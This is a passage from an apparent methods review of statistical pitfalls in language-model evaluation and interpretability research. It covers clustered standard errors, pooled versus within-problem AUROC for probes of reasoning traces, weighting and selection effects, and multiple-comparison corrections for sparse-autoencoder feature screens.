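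With so few numbers, the standard error itself becomes unreliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores and counted how often the intervals contained the true score. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If a model gets 10 out of 10 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, runs from 72% to 100%.

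In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small, nested datasets, clustered standard errors did not give intervals with the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did, but the test favored that model because the simulated data came from it. When Bowyer and colleagues varied the assumptions in the simpler settings, the Bayesian intervals generally remained at least as good as the standard ones.

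The cluster bootstrap draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's rollouts together, and recalculates the result for each draw. The spread of these results is the estimate of uncertainty. The method works for statistics that have no simple formula, but it needs a fair number of clusters. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, but only 85% of the time with 10. On SWE-bench, the intervals contained it 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one, because resampling a single project returns the same data every time.

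When there are few clusters, an estimate of how much they vary has to come from outside the sample. Qiu estimated ρ from separate pilot data and widened the naive interval by the square root of the design effect, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs. Pilots with at least 15 source questions gave tolerable predictions, but smaller ones were erratic. The correction failed for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which is not a plain average of the attempts, and coverage fell as low as 76%. Importance scores based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence aren't plain averages either, so the correction needs to be tested on them before it is relied on.

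Multilevel models, also called mixed models, estimate the variation at each level together with the effect of interest, and can handle crossed data such as twelve models run on the same problems. Their results depend on including the right random effects. A random intercept gives every prompt its own baseline, and a random slope also lets the *effect* differ between prompts. If planning matters on some prompts and not on others, a model with only random intercepts will still give too small a p-value. Bogdan considers multilevel regression the most technically proper way to analyze his matrices, but prefers simple averages because few interpretability readers know the method.

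The equivalent precaution for probes is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all data from one cluster on the same side of the split. This prevents overlap between clusters in the training and test data from inflating the test score, but the probe may still learn quirks of individual responses. Splitting by response is not enough if several responses answer the same prompt. Qiu first split GSM-Symbolic by template, separately at each difficulty level, and then noticed that templates at different levels came from the same original questions. Of roughly 35 questions in the pilot data, between 28 and 37 (depending on the split) also appeared in the data meant for testing.

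A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and checks how often shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one. With nested data, researchers should shuffle within each prompt, so that differences between prompts stay intact. This works for labels that vary within a prompt, such as sentence types. If every rollout of a prompt has the same label, researchers have to shuffle the labels of whole prompts. With ten prompts, five of each kind, there are only 252 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is .008. Shuffling the labels of single sentences also destroys the resemblance between neighbours, which can make the real result look more exceptional than it is. Shifting the whole sequence of labels along the trace is safer. A shuffle within prompts tests only whether the labels matter on the sampled prompts. To extend the claim to other prompts, researchers also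 have to show that the effect recurs across prompts.

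## Does a pooled pattern reflect the model's reasoning or the mix of problems?

A score can have a high AUROC on pooled attempts even if it depends only on the problem and not on how each attempt is going. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems, and solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The score is 0.9 for every attempt at the first problem and 0.1 for every attempt at the second. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn success scores higher than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counted as half. In 81% of draws (0.9 × 0.9), the success comes from the first problem and the failure from the second, so the score ranks them correctly. In 1% it is the other way round. In the remaining 18%, both attempts are at the same problem, so their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

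The 0.90 correctly measures how well the score ranks attempts across these problems, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence about reasoning. Clustered standard errors would widen the interval around 0.90 without correcting that mistake.

Pooling can also reverse a pattern, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that the model succeeds on an easy problem in 95% of traces with backtracking and 90% of those without, and on a hard problem in 15% and 10%, respectively. If the model backtracks in 20 of 100 easy traces and 80 of 100 hard ones, the pooled success rate is 31% with backtracking and 74% without it. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that backtracking is harmful, although it helps by 5 points on each problem.

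### Splitting the AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how much of a pooled AUROC comes from each source:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

λ is the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem (and by the same model, if there are several). AUROC_within is the score's AUROC on those pairs, and AUROC_between is its AUROC on the rest. In the example, λ is 0.18, AUROC_within is 0.5 and AUROC_between is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. Any score that depends only on the question has an AUROC_within of exactly 0.5, because it ties on every pair from the same problem.

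With one attempt per problem, no pair shares a problem, so λ is 0 and the within part drops out of the formula. Even a perfect pooled AUROC then couldn't show that the score tracks individual attempts. A few attempts per problem barely change this. If each of 100 problems has ten attempts, five of them successful, there are 25 same-problem pairs per problem. That makes 2,500 out of 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, so λ is 1%. Raising the within part from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.005, so the within part has to be calculated separately.

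### A published result, taken apart

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) collected one trace for each of 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard, and trained a linear probe to predict success from the model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.84, which David interpreted as a sign that models assess their own success early.

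Qwen3-8B, the main model, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. A score based only on whether a problem is in the easy or hard half would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77, by the same arithmetic as above. David also reported AUROCs of 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but each half contains 750 different problems, so difficulty still varies considerably within each half.

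Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt at it succeeds. His proxy scores each attempt by the share of the *other* attempts at the same problem that succeeded, so it uses neither the trace nor the question. On 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 generations for 91,573 problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876), although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to score from. Published AUROCs for probes of internal states range from 0.79 to 0.95. The proxy reached 0.917 on a different model's attempts at 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts per question. Hallucination detection research has a similar problem. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes datasets in which a detector can predict errors from the subject of the question, because the error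 rate is close to 0 or 1 in many subjects.

The proxy shows that difficulty could explain the published numbers. To test whether it did, Bulut reconstructed David's probe on a dataset with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919), close to the original. He then evaluated the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, 5,632 traces in total. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) and was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions he checked, up to 512 tokens.

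This is strong evidence that the reconstructed probe detects features of the problem, not of the attempt. It is weaker evidence about David's probe, because the two behave differently later in the trace. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for the first hundred tokens, while Bulut's pooled figure had dropped to 0.586 by token 16 and was about 0.55 from token 32. Bulut thinks the probe picks up information from the prompt that fades as the model writes. That may be right for his data, but it may not apply to David's, because the models differ and David's 1,500 problems gave his probe many more examples of hard problems.

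A probe trained on pooled data might miss a within-problem signal, so Bulut looked for one after the planned analyses. He subtracted each problem's average activations and retrained the probe. The AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) at token 32, and slightly above chance after that. He also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At token 4, three of these probes clearly separated successful from failed traces, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In two of those three problems, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered almost without reasoning. The third is less convincing because, when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 problems reached an AUROC as high as 0.76 by chance.

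He had also preregistered a test on his own data from two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used only the model's identity and facts about the question, such as its topic, length and official difficulty level. He then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, including how uncertain the model was about each next token and how fast its activations changed. On 33 held-out attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 (interval −0.054 to 0.167). For a second outcome, whether a fresh attempt could solve the problem within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC changed by −0.090 (interval −0.213 to 0.033).

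Bulut calls this an absence of detected gain, which is fair because the interval includes a gain of 0.15, and a gain that size would be important. The test was also smaller than it looks, because the baseline for Gemma already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly and no further signal could improve on it. The result depends mostly on 17 attempts by Ministral, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

### Restarting as a control

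Bulut applied similar thinking to breakthroughs, the moments when a model seems to see the solution. Researchers look for them by resampling continuations from successive points in a trace and counting a sudden rise in the success rate as a breakthrough. But continuations usually have a token limit, so the success rate can jump either because the trace so far contains an insight or because the remaining work has become short enough to fit within the limit.

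The control is to let the model start again with the same total number of tokens. For example, 1,024-token continuations from a 2,000-token prefix are compared with fresh attempts of 3,024 tokens. Bulut ran this control on 89 MATH problems with both models, for a total of 178 cases. He classified one case as prefix-limited, meaning that continuations succeeded at least 75% of the time, matched restarts succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often, and restarts with 4,096 tokens still succeeded less than 75% of the time.

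Counting all 178 cases makes breakthroughs look slightly rarer than they are. In 84 cases the model never got a solution reliably enough to count, and in 43 it did so from the first 16 tokens. Only the other 51 had much chance of showing a breakthrough partway through, and one in 51 is still rare.

The prefixes did help, since continuing from a long prefix beat restarting in all nine cases with an exactly matched comparison, by a median of 31 points. But in 11 of the 13 long-prefix cases Bulut examined, a fresh attempt also reached the 75% threshold when it had a larger budget. Bulut interprets this to mean that earlier reasoning mostly saves tokens and seldom makes an unreachable solution reachable.

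The two models also failed for different reasons, so an average over both would not describe either one accurately. Among problems they couldn't solve almost immediately, the share Ministral solved from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while the share Gemma solved stayed at 10 to 12%.

These results come from small models compressed to 4-bit precision, with one base trace per case and four to eight attempts for most measurements. Except for the difficulty proxy on science questions, all the results are on mathematics problems. For the reconstructed probe, Bulut obtained activations by feeding the original text through a compressed copy of the model, whose next-token predictions matched the text about 91% of the time. He doesn't claim that activations never contain information about the attempt, and he expects that larger models or other domains could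 give a different answer.

### When a within-problem signal exists

Other work from 2026 does find such signals. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic questions, using only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On 1,164 questions, adding activations to the model's token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as how many steps the proof needed, the gain shrank to 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109), which so far agrees with Bulut.

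But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe picked the correct one in 74% of 73 pairs (64 to 83%). Difficulty can't explain that, but timing might. In most pairs the incorrect answer committed to a conclusion first, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. It seems to detect when the model is rushing to a conclusion. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, so activations aren't needed to detect this.

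Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied models that write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Their probes separated passing from failing programs for the same task with AUROCs of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. To check that the probes weren't detecting style, the researchers made tiny edits that kept the code runnable, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and one model's probe still reached 0.67. However, the probes read finished attempts, which already contain any errors. The model's own confidence was about as informative as the probe (0.838 against 0.842 in one comparison, on only 19 problems).

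| Study | What the probe reads | Across problems | Within a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, mathematics | First 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Kirin, logic | First 48 tokens | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Kirin, school mathematics | First 96 tokens | 0.632 | 0.53 |
| Miglani and colleagues, code | Finished program | not reported | 0.68 to 0.82 |

The two columns can differ in either direction. On mathematics, neither Bulut nor Kirin showed a reliable early signal about the attempt, though Kirin's interval runs from 0.45 to 0.61. The logic result did not clearly repeat on a second version of the same model, where the probe was right in 57% of pairs (46 to 67%).

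### What counts as one vote

An average over many traces also depends on whether sentences, traces or problems get equal weight. Suppose ten traces have 50 sentences each, of which 20% express doubt, and two traces have 500 sentences each, of which 60% do. Counting sentences gives 700 out of 1,500, or 47%. Averaging the percentages of the twelve traces gives 27%. If all the short traces come from one problem and both long ones from another, averaging by problem gives 40%.

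All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence expresses doubt, which might matter to someone paying for a monitor by the sentence. The second describes a typical trace in this sample, and the third describes a typical problem. A paper that says "the model expresses doubt 47% of the time" misleads readers if they picture a typical trace. Counting tokens instead of sentences would change the figure again if sentences expressing doubt were longer or shorter than others.

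Hard problems tend to produce long traces, so counting every sentence equally usually gives harder problems more weight. In the data of Bogdan and colleagues, the 95% interval for mean trace length is 116.7 to 171.8 sentences over 20 traces, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 60 sentences. Under this weighting, a trace one standard deviation longer than the mean would get about 2.4 times the weight of a trace one standard deviation shorter.

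Training a probe can also weight traces unequally. A common method labels every step of a trace with the trace's final result and trains the probe on all the steps. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that this counts each trace once per step, so the probe learns mostly from long traces. Bulut's within-problem average instead gave more weight to problems with many failures. The three separable problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they received 4% of the weight. They would have received 14% if each problem had been weighted equally.

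### Which problems and traces get in

Because *Thought Anchors* kept only problems of medium difficulty, its averages describe problems near the limit of the model's ability. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy depended strongly on the length of the reasoning for questions that a model could partly solve. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest. A study of only medium-difficulty problems would therefore find a much larger effect of length than a study of the whole benchmark.

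The filter is also imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a problem will get seven or fewer of ten attempts right about 7% of the time, so some fairly easy problems can fall below the 75% upper limit.

Within-problem analysis has a similar restriction because it can only use problems with both successes and failures. Bulut kept the 22 of his 128 problems where the outcome varied enough. The analysis controls for difficulty, but its claims apply only to problems with mixed outcomes. The control is still worth using, but a report of a within-problem AUROC should state how many problems were left out.

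Selecting traces by outcome causes a different distortion. Suppose a model solves a problem 75% of the time, and 10% of the sentences in its correct traces express doubt, compared with 50% in its incorrect traces. Averaging one trace of each kind gives 30%, but the model's average over all attempts is 20%, because only a quarter of its attempts are incorrect.

Keeping only successful traces can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. Suppose a sentence's effect is the change in the probability of a correct answer from before it to after it. Over all attempts, these changes average to zero, because the probability before a sentence is the average over everything the model might write next. But a successful trace must end at 100%. If the model solves the problem half the time, the effects add up to +50 percentage points in every successful trace and −50 in every failed one.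 A researcher who looks only at successes will therefore find that sentences help on average, however the model reasons.

The kinds of reasoning steps that matter most can also differ between correct and incorrect responses. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the probability of the model's final answer, using 50 continuations per step. For a small model without its extended thinking mode, the steps that were most often consequential expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work in correct responses, but stated the final answer in incorrect ones. Any ranking of step types across both groups would therefore depend on the proportion of incorrect responses in the sample.

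### Position and length

Planning sentences tend to come earlier in a trace than calculations, so a difference in importance between them might come from position, since the outcome is usually less settled early on. Bogdan and colleagues plotted the average importance of each sentence type against its average position, which shows the problem but doesn't correct for it.

Du and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked whether language models can judge which steps matter. Only 1.8% of steps were consequential, meaning that they changed the probability by more than 10 points. Judges working from the text did poorly, and the best reached about a ninth of the score that measurement noise would allow. This isn't surprising, given that one solution contained two similar self-checks, and the first changed nothing while the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Judges that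 the team had specially trained reached about half of the attainable score on incorrect responses but only 10 to 20% on correct ones. Du and colleagues suspect that part of this gap is spurious, because wrong responses often have a consequential final-answer step that a judge can find without understanding the reasoning.

Subhnil and colleagues compared this kind of shortcut with probes trained to locate the step after which a failed trace could no longer be rescued. In the smaller of two models, that step typically came about 70% of the way through. A rule that used only the trace's length and always picked the same relative position came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained on the model's activations reached 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Without the rule for comparison, 46% might have looked like a success. Averaging five probes did slightly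 better than the rule in one of two versions. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per step, so noise may have hidden some real ability.

The usual remedy is to add position or length to a linear regression, but this removes only the straight-line part of the relationship. Suppose importance depends on position alone, falling along a parabola from 1 at both ends of a trace to 0 in the middle. Suppose also that planning and checking fill the first and last fifths, and calculation fills the rest. The average importance is then 0.65 for planning and checking and 0.12 for calculation. The best straight line through a symmetrical curve is flat, so the regression estimates no effect of position and assigns the whole gap of 0.53 to sentence type, which has no effect. *To Think or Not to Think* reports a curved relationship with length, in which accuracy on partly solvable questions peaked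 near the average length of correct answers and fell on both sides.

Comparing sentences from the same tenth of the same trace requires no assumption about how the measurement varies with position. In the invented example, it would also show that no tenth contains both sentence types, so no adjustment could separate the effect of type from that of position. When some tenths contain both types, the comparison uses only those tenths.

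A second weakness of regression is that the measured variable may be a poor stand-in for the real one. An official difficulty level reflects what people find hard, which isn't exactly what a given model finds hard. If a rough control cuts an effect by half, a better one might remove the rest. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for predicting the final result had an AUROC of 0.81. Regressing out length, difficulty and similar variables lowered it to 0.73 in one model and 0.72 in the other. Some of the remaining predictive power could still come from difficulty.

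Conditioning on the question controls for every property of the question, measured or not. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question from ten models and subtracted each question's average from both trace length and correctness before correlating them. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct, even among answers to the same question. Pooling had also hidden a pattern in Claude 3.7, which showed no significant correlations over the whole science benchmark but did show them within the benchmark's hard graduate-level questions.

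Length still varies between attempts at the same question, so conditioning on the question doesn't settle how to interpret differences in length. In two of Bulut's separable problems, the failed traces were the short ones. If a model fails because it answers without reasoning, adjusting for length would remove the effect the researcher hoped to find. Researchers need to adjust for length to claim that activations add something beyond it, but not to claim that rushing leads to errors.

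Plotting results by token position can also mislead, because short traces drop out along the way. David had 1,500 traces at token 4 but 566 at token 512, and most of those remaining came from hard problems. He recognised that the falling accuracy of his probe reflected this change in the sample. Following the same traces throughout avoids the problem, but the results then describe only long traces.

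### What difficulty signals are good for

A probe that identifies hard questions can be useful for some purposes even if its score carries no information about the model's particular attempt. For example, a company could use it to send hard questions to a more expensive model. Pooled AUROC is the right measure for that use, but the probe should still have to outperform a predictor that uses only the question, since that predictor takes less compute and can run before the model has written anything.

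Bulut makes this argument himself, but he extends it to choosing the best of several traces for the same problem, which he says also exploits difficulty. That choice can't exploit difficulty, because a pure difficulty score is the same for every attempt at a problem and gives no reason to prefer one.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, measured how much the distinction matters in practice. They had nine models answer each question many times and took a majority vote weighted by confidence, which they obtained in several ways. When a model rated its answer 0 or 1, the ratings were the best calibrated across questions, with an average error of 0.005 after rescaling, but the least useful for weighting votes. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the correct one got the higher rating only 52.2% of the time, and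 weighting by these ratings cut the number of samples needed by 10%. The probability that the model assigned to the rating "1" was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.030, but it was higher for the correct answer 62.3% of the time and cut the samples needed by 46%.

Deciding when to withhold an answer falls in between, since both the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the attempt matter. Kirin's probe raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the model could decline 30% of the questions. But once the model had answered a question several times, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond the agreement among its answers.

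## How many comparisons were made, and what corrects for them?

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small boxes that make up the scanner's image, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen passed at p < .001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About 8 would pass by chance. The excess isn't surprising, because the software averages each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to come in groups. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a lenient error rate of 25%.

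Corrections like these were standard in brain-imaging software, but researchers often left them out. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found a correction in 74% of the 260 studies of this type that *NeuroImage* published in 2008. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters used one. Interpretability researchers who screen SAE features may run thirty times as many tests as there were voxels in the salmon.

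### Families and error rates

A family of comparisons consists of every test a researcher would have reported if it had come out significant. *Thought Anchors* sorts sentences into eight types, which makes 28 possible pairs. If someone compares all 28 at the .05 level and no type differs from any other, the chance of at least one significant result is about one half. It would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, if the tests were independent, but they aren't, since each type appears in seven of them.

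The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family of comparisons. It is the right rate to limit when a single false finding would do damage, for example if a company planned to build a safety monitor on one feature. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared. Controlling it is a more lenient standard, which suits a screening step in which someone will check every finding anyway.

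### Three corrections on ten p-values

Suppose ten tests give the p-values below, sorted by size, and the researcher wants an error rate of .05. Without a correction, six of the tests count as significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .001 | .005 | .0050 | .005 |
| 2 | .0052 | .005 | .0056 | .010 |
| 3 | .009 | .005 | .0063 | .015 |
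| 4 | .021 | .005 | .0071 | .020 |
| 5 | .024 | .005 | .0083 | .025 |
| 6 | .041 | .005 | .0100 | .030 |
| 7 | .12 | .005 | .0125 | .035 |
| 8 | .34 | .005 | .0167 | .040 |
| 9 | .55 | .005 | .0250 | .045 |
| 10 | .81 | .005 | .0500 | .050 |

Bonferroni divides the error rate by the number of tests, so a result is significant only if its p-value is at or below .05/10 = .005, and one finding remains. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 10 × .005 = .05. This holds however the tests depend on one another, but the threshold is stricter than it needs to be when they are strongly correlated.

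Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with .05/10, the next with .05/9, then .05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here the second p-value passes (.0052 against .0056) and the third fails, so two findings remain. Like Bonferroni, Holm limits the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. It never declares fewer findings than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except for its simpler arithmetic.

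Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. The limit at rank k is k × .05/10. The researcher finds the *largest* rank at which the p-value is within its limit and declares everything up to that rank. Here that is rank 5, so five findings remain, including the fourth, which missed its own limit. The reasoning is that if no test had a real effect, about 10 × .025 = 0.25 p-values would fall below the rank-5 limit of .025 by chance, and 0.25 is 5% of the five declared.

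This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. A version that holds under any dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and would leave one finding in the example. For 262,000 tests the divisor is about 13. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) notes that in practice the ordinary version usually stays below its intended rate on dependent tests, but that the share of false findings can vary enormously from one dataset to the next. For example, if 500 irrelevant features are near copies of one another, it can happen that none of them passes in most datasets and all 500 pass in a few. The share of false findings can then average 5% over many datasets even though most of the findings in a particular dataset are false.

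### A quarter of a million features

Large SAEs now have about 262,000 features. If a researcher tests each one for an association with some behaviour at the .05 level, and none is associated with it, about 13,100 will still be significant. Bonferroni correction requires p below 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. A permutation test with N shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(N+1), so it would need more than five million shuffles to reach that threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg is just as strict if only one feature has an effect, but if 1,000 features pass, its threshold rises to .00019.

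One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to filter the features before testing them. The filter must not use the labels, or the p-values will not be valid, and even a filter that ignores the labels can still choose poor features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked features by how often they fire, which selected the ones that are always on. The top token for every "most interpretable" feature on that list was "the".

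A test on the maximum statistic avoids the five million shuffles. The researcher shuffles the labels 1,000 times, each time recalculating the association for all 262,000 features and recording only the largest. A feature counts as significant if its association under the original labels exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the family-wise error rate. Because each shuffle keeps the correlations between features, a group of near copies raises the threshold little more than a single feature would. As with any permutation test, the shuffling has to preserve the cluster structure of the data.

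The third option is to search in one part of the data and test in another. If 20 features survive the search, the test needs a Bonferroni threshold of .0025, however many features the researcher searched. Bennett and colleagues also allow a lenient threshold for the search if the later test uses independent data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* split 1,200 text sequences 60/20/20 to train the SAE, choose features and evaluate them on separate text. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a candidate after the search, validated after it passes held-out tests with matched controls, and causal only after interventions on it have the expected effect.

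Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix inaccurate p-values. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 16,384 features of a protein model. For each feature, the researchers compare how many sequences it fires on among those with a property and those without it, then convert the counts to a p-value with a normal approximation, which can be badly wrong for features that rarely fire. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sequences have the property, and a feature fires on three sequences, two of them among the 100. If the feature were unrelated to the property, the exact probability of two or more of the three having it would be about .0003, so about five of 16,384 such features would do this by chance. The normal approximation gives a p-value around 10⁻³⁰, which passes any correction.

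### Screening features over a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for features that change as a model learns. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray one another. They did one successful and one unsuccessful training run, each with 25 batches of 128 episodes, or 6,400 episodes across both runs. The main analysis used 900 episodes from the successful run, 36 from each batch.

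They fed the transcripts to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, instead of looking inside the trained model, and recorded which of Gemma's 262,000 SAE features fired on the agent's own text. The features therefore describe what the agent wrote. For each episode they summarised each feature in four ways (whether it fired at all, its maximum, its mean and its sum), and they correlated each summary with the training step using two measures. That gives eight scores per feature, or about 2.1 million in total. A language model then described the high-scoring features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones into "meta-features" such as "adopting an imperial persona".

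Yan and colleagues used the correlations only to nominate candidates and did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The threshold after correction would depend on the unit of analysis. With 900 independent episodes, a correlation of 0.17 would satisfy Bonferroni for 262,000 features. But the training step takes only 25 values, and if each batch counts as one observation, the correlation has to be about 0.84. Even that threshold is lenient, because neighbouring batches resemble each other and anything that drifts during a run will correlate with time. Around 60% of all features correlated positively with the training step, so there may have been a general drift, such as towards longer messages, which would raise the sums.

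For validation, three language-model judges compared two 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and predicted which came later. They judged 50 pairs per hypothesis, both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it improved accuracy with p < .05 on McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from wrong to right with the number that changed from right to wrong. 26 of 29 meta-features passed, as did 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the episodes.

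There was no correction at this stage either, but it would hardly matter. Fewer than two of the 63 hypotheses should pass by chance, and 38 did. The five meta-features with the largest improvements all had p < .0001, which is low enough for Bonferroni over 63 tests. (The test does count three judges' answers to the same pair as independent, which makes the p-values too small.)

The choice of passages is a more serious weakness. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, Yan and colleagues drew the late passage from text where the feature was highly active and the early passage at random. A judge told that royal titles increase with training can correctly pick the passage containing them as the late one, even if such titles were equally common throughout. Success shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the behaviour became more frequent. When they drew both passages at random,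 the average improvement for single features was 7 points instead of 8, which is better evidence of a real trend. The 90% pass rate for meta-features comes from the first design.

Then 32 people did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. Eight hypotheses raised accuracy above the 48% that people reached without one, and ten lowered it. The average change over all 18 was less than one percentage point. The study collected 277 responses, so each hypothesis had only about 15, including those given without it, and an accuracy based on eight answers has a standard error of about 18 points. Two hypotheses substantially raised accuracy for both judges and people: dividing the map into spheres of influence (+42 points for judges, +52 for people) and the imperial persona (+47 and +35). The hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered people's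 by 28, partly because several of the passages people saw contained no foreign language.

Yan and colleagues last tested ten of the hypotheses by adding them to the prompt of an untrained model. The model's average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7 (reported t = 2.91, p = .006). The paper describes ten games per condition, but the printed means and standard deviations give that t only if there were twenty games per condition. With ten, t is 2.06 and p is just above .05.

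The study is unusual in testing whether its explanations are useful, and it publishes the failures. Three experts had rated the summary-based hypotheses as the most helpful, but these did worst with the judges. All of the evidence on how behaviour changes with successful training comes from one run, so the study can't separate the general effects of training on Diplomacy from effects particular to that run.

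### The same design on a robot

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, screened 2,048 SAE features of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran the model in simulation from 50 starting positions on each of ten household tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 rollouts succeeded. For each feature, they calculated the success rate in the 30 rollouts where it was most active. The lowest rate was 1 in 30, which four features shared, and the highest was 28 in 30.

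Rogers and colleagues did not correct for testing 2,048 features. The correction matters because success rates varied from 12% to 80% between tasks. If every rollout had a 51.6% chance of success, one success or none in 30 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁸, too small to expect by chance even among 2,048 features. But for three of the four failure features, all 30 rollouts came from the hardest task, putting two moka pots on a stove, where only 6 of 50 rollouts succeeded. Choosing 30 of those 50 at random gives one success or none about 3% of the time. If about 100 of the 2,048 features respond mainly to that task, about three of them would look like failure features by chance. Similarly, two success features with 27 successes in 30 drew only on the easiest task, where random choice does as well about 4% of the time.

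The fourth failure feature, number 480, is more convincing. Its top 30 rollouts came from four tasks, and in the recordings the robot reaches an object and then stalls. But the ranking used all the rollouts, so this association has not been tested on new ones.

The researchers used held-out clips to test the written description of each feature. A model that saw only the description predicted where the feature would be active with a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when descriptions were swapped between features. The description of one of the three moka-pot features scored 0.42, worse than chance. Rogers and colleagues consider the method validated in aggregate and treat individual descriptions as hypotheses, which seems right. Both studies used their held-out data to test whether a description fits a feature, but their main claims are about whether the feature is associated with success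 or with training.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate without p-values, using a method from *Panning for Gold*. The method gives each feature a fake copy, called a knockoff, that has the same statistical relationships to the other features but no link to the label beyond what the real features carry. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff.

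A valid set of knockoffs has two properties. The researcher makes them without looking at the labels, and swapping any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the whole collection unchanged. For features that follow a multivariate bell curve with covariance matrix Σ, Candès and colleagues give a recipe. One draws the knockoffs X̃ from a bell curve with

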